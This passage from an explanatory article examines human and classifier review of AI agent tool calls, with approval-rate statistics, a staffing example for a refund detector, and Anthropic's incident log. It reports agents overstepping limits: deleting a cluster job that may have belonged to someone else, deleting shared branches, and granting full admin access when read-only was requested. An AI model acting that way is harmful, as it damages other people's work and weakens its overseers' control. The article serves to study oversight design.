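Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it does not report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode stopped in the same sessions. The difference is large enough that this is unlikely to reverse the result. A second, weaker comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences between the users could explain part of the gap.

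The experiment may not fully apply to someone reviewing refunds. The testers had no stake in the code, and approving a command let them get on with their task. An employee whose job is to review refunds knows more about refunds and has more reason to refuse. But bad refund calls may be harder to spot, because an invented order number looks exactly like a real one, while the dangerous commands were recognisable from their text.

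Hospitals have a related problem, known as alert fatigue, with prescribing software that warns doctors about drug interactions. The comparison is limited because a doctor may be right to dismiss a warning, knowing that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. A reviewer who sees only a tool's name and an order number has no such knowledge. The doctor may also be in more of a hurry, with far more at stake.

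People review some requests from agents carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe what the agent intends in terms the user can judge. Many users avoid individual requests. 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

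### A staffing example

Suppose the example detector from earlier, with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, screens 10,000 calls a day. If 5% of the calls are wrong, as before, it flags 300 wrong calls and 950 correct ones, or 12.5% of the total. At 30 seconds per flag, a person would need about 10.4 hours to review all 1,250. That is almost two full-time jobs if each person can do six hours of concentrated review a day.

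The false-alarm rate determines most of this workload.

| Share of calls that are wrong | False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1,250 | 24% | 10.4 hours |
| 2% | 10% | 1,100 | 11% | 9.2 hours |
| 5% | 1% | 395 | 76% | 3.3 hours |

Switching to an agent that gets only 2% of its calls wrong saves little more than an hour, and it makes the reviewers' work more monotonous because eight of every nine flags are now false alarms. Cutting the detector's false-alarm rate to 1% saves seven hours.

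Reviewers who catch 90% of the flagged errors would stop 270 of the 500 wrong calls, since the detector misses the other 200. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop about 41. The testers did worst after 50 prompts, which these reviewers would reach in 25 minutes.

Calls don't arrive evenly either. If half the day's flags, 625, come within three hours, one reviewer can clear 360 of them in that time. The other 265 customers are still waiting, and the last waits more than two hours.

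### What the reviewer needs to see

In both LangChain and OpenAI's library, a pending call comes with the tool's name and arguments. For the refund, these are `issue_refund`, 73184 and `customer_request`. A correct call would look the same, so the reviewer needs evidence from outside the call to catch the invented number.

| What the screen shows | How the software gets it | What the reviewer learns |
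|---|---|---|
| "A refund for the order I placed on Monday" | From the customer's message | Which order she means |
| 73184 appears nowhere before this call | By searching the messages and tool results | The agent had no source for the number |
| The owner, date, items and price of order 73184 | By looking up the order without changing it | Whether this is Monday's order |
| Her other recent orders | By looking them up | Which number would be right |

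The second row exposes an invented number, and the third exposes a real number that belongs to the wrong order. Ordinary code can fill in every row. LangChain lets the developer supply a function that writes the description shown to the reviewer, and that function can include these rows. Without them, the reviewer would have to search the conversation and the order system by hand, which would take more than 30 seconds.

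The agent's own explanation should take up less of the reviewer's screen, because a confident sentence such as "this is the order from Monday" could mislead a person into approving a bad call. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input to prevent the same mistake.

When the reviewer is the customer, the confirmation screen can be much simpler than an employee's. She cannot tell whether order number 73184 is correct, but if the application asks whether she wants 24 dollars back for the headphones she ordered on Wednesday, she will probably notice if any of that is wrong. She also knows which order she meant, which an employee can only infer from her message.

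### Incidents involving a wrong argument

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on the computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else. In another, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it deleted branches from the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies.

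The job name came from a tool result, so a checker that checked only whether each value had a source would have allowed the call, just as it would allow a refund for Wednesday's order.

Auto mode has blocked at least one call with a wrong argument in live use. According to Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. The classifier blocked the call because the role did not match the request. It could detect the mismatch from the user's message and the call alone, without the tool results.

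Anthropic selected these examples to explain its product, so they don't show how often such errors occur or how many go unnoticed. Anthropic doesn't report whether token probabilities, repeated sampling or a probe would have flagged any of them. A company with a similar log could find out by running its detectors on the saved calls, along with a sample of ordinary calls to measure false alarms. It could use token probabilities and activations only if it had recorded them or could run the same model again.
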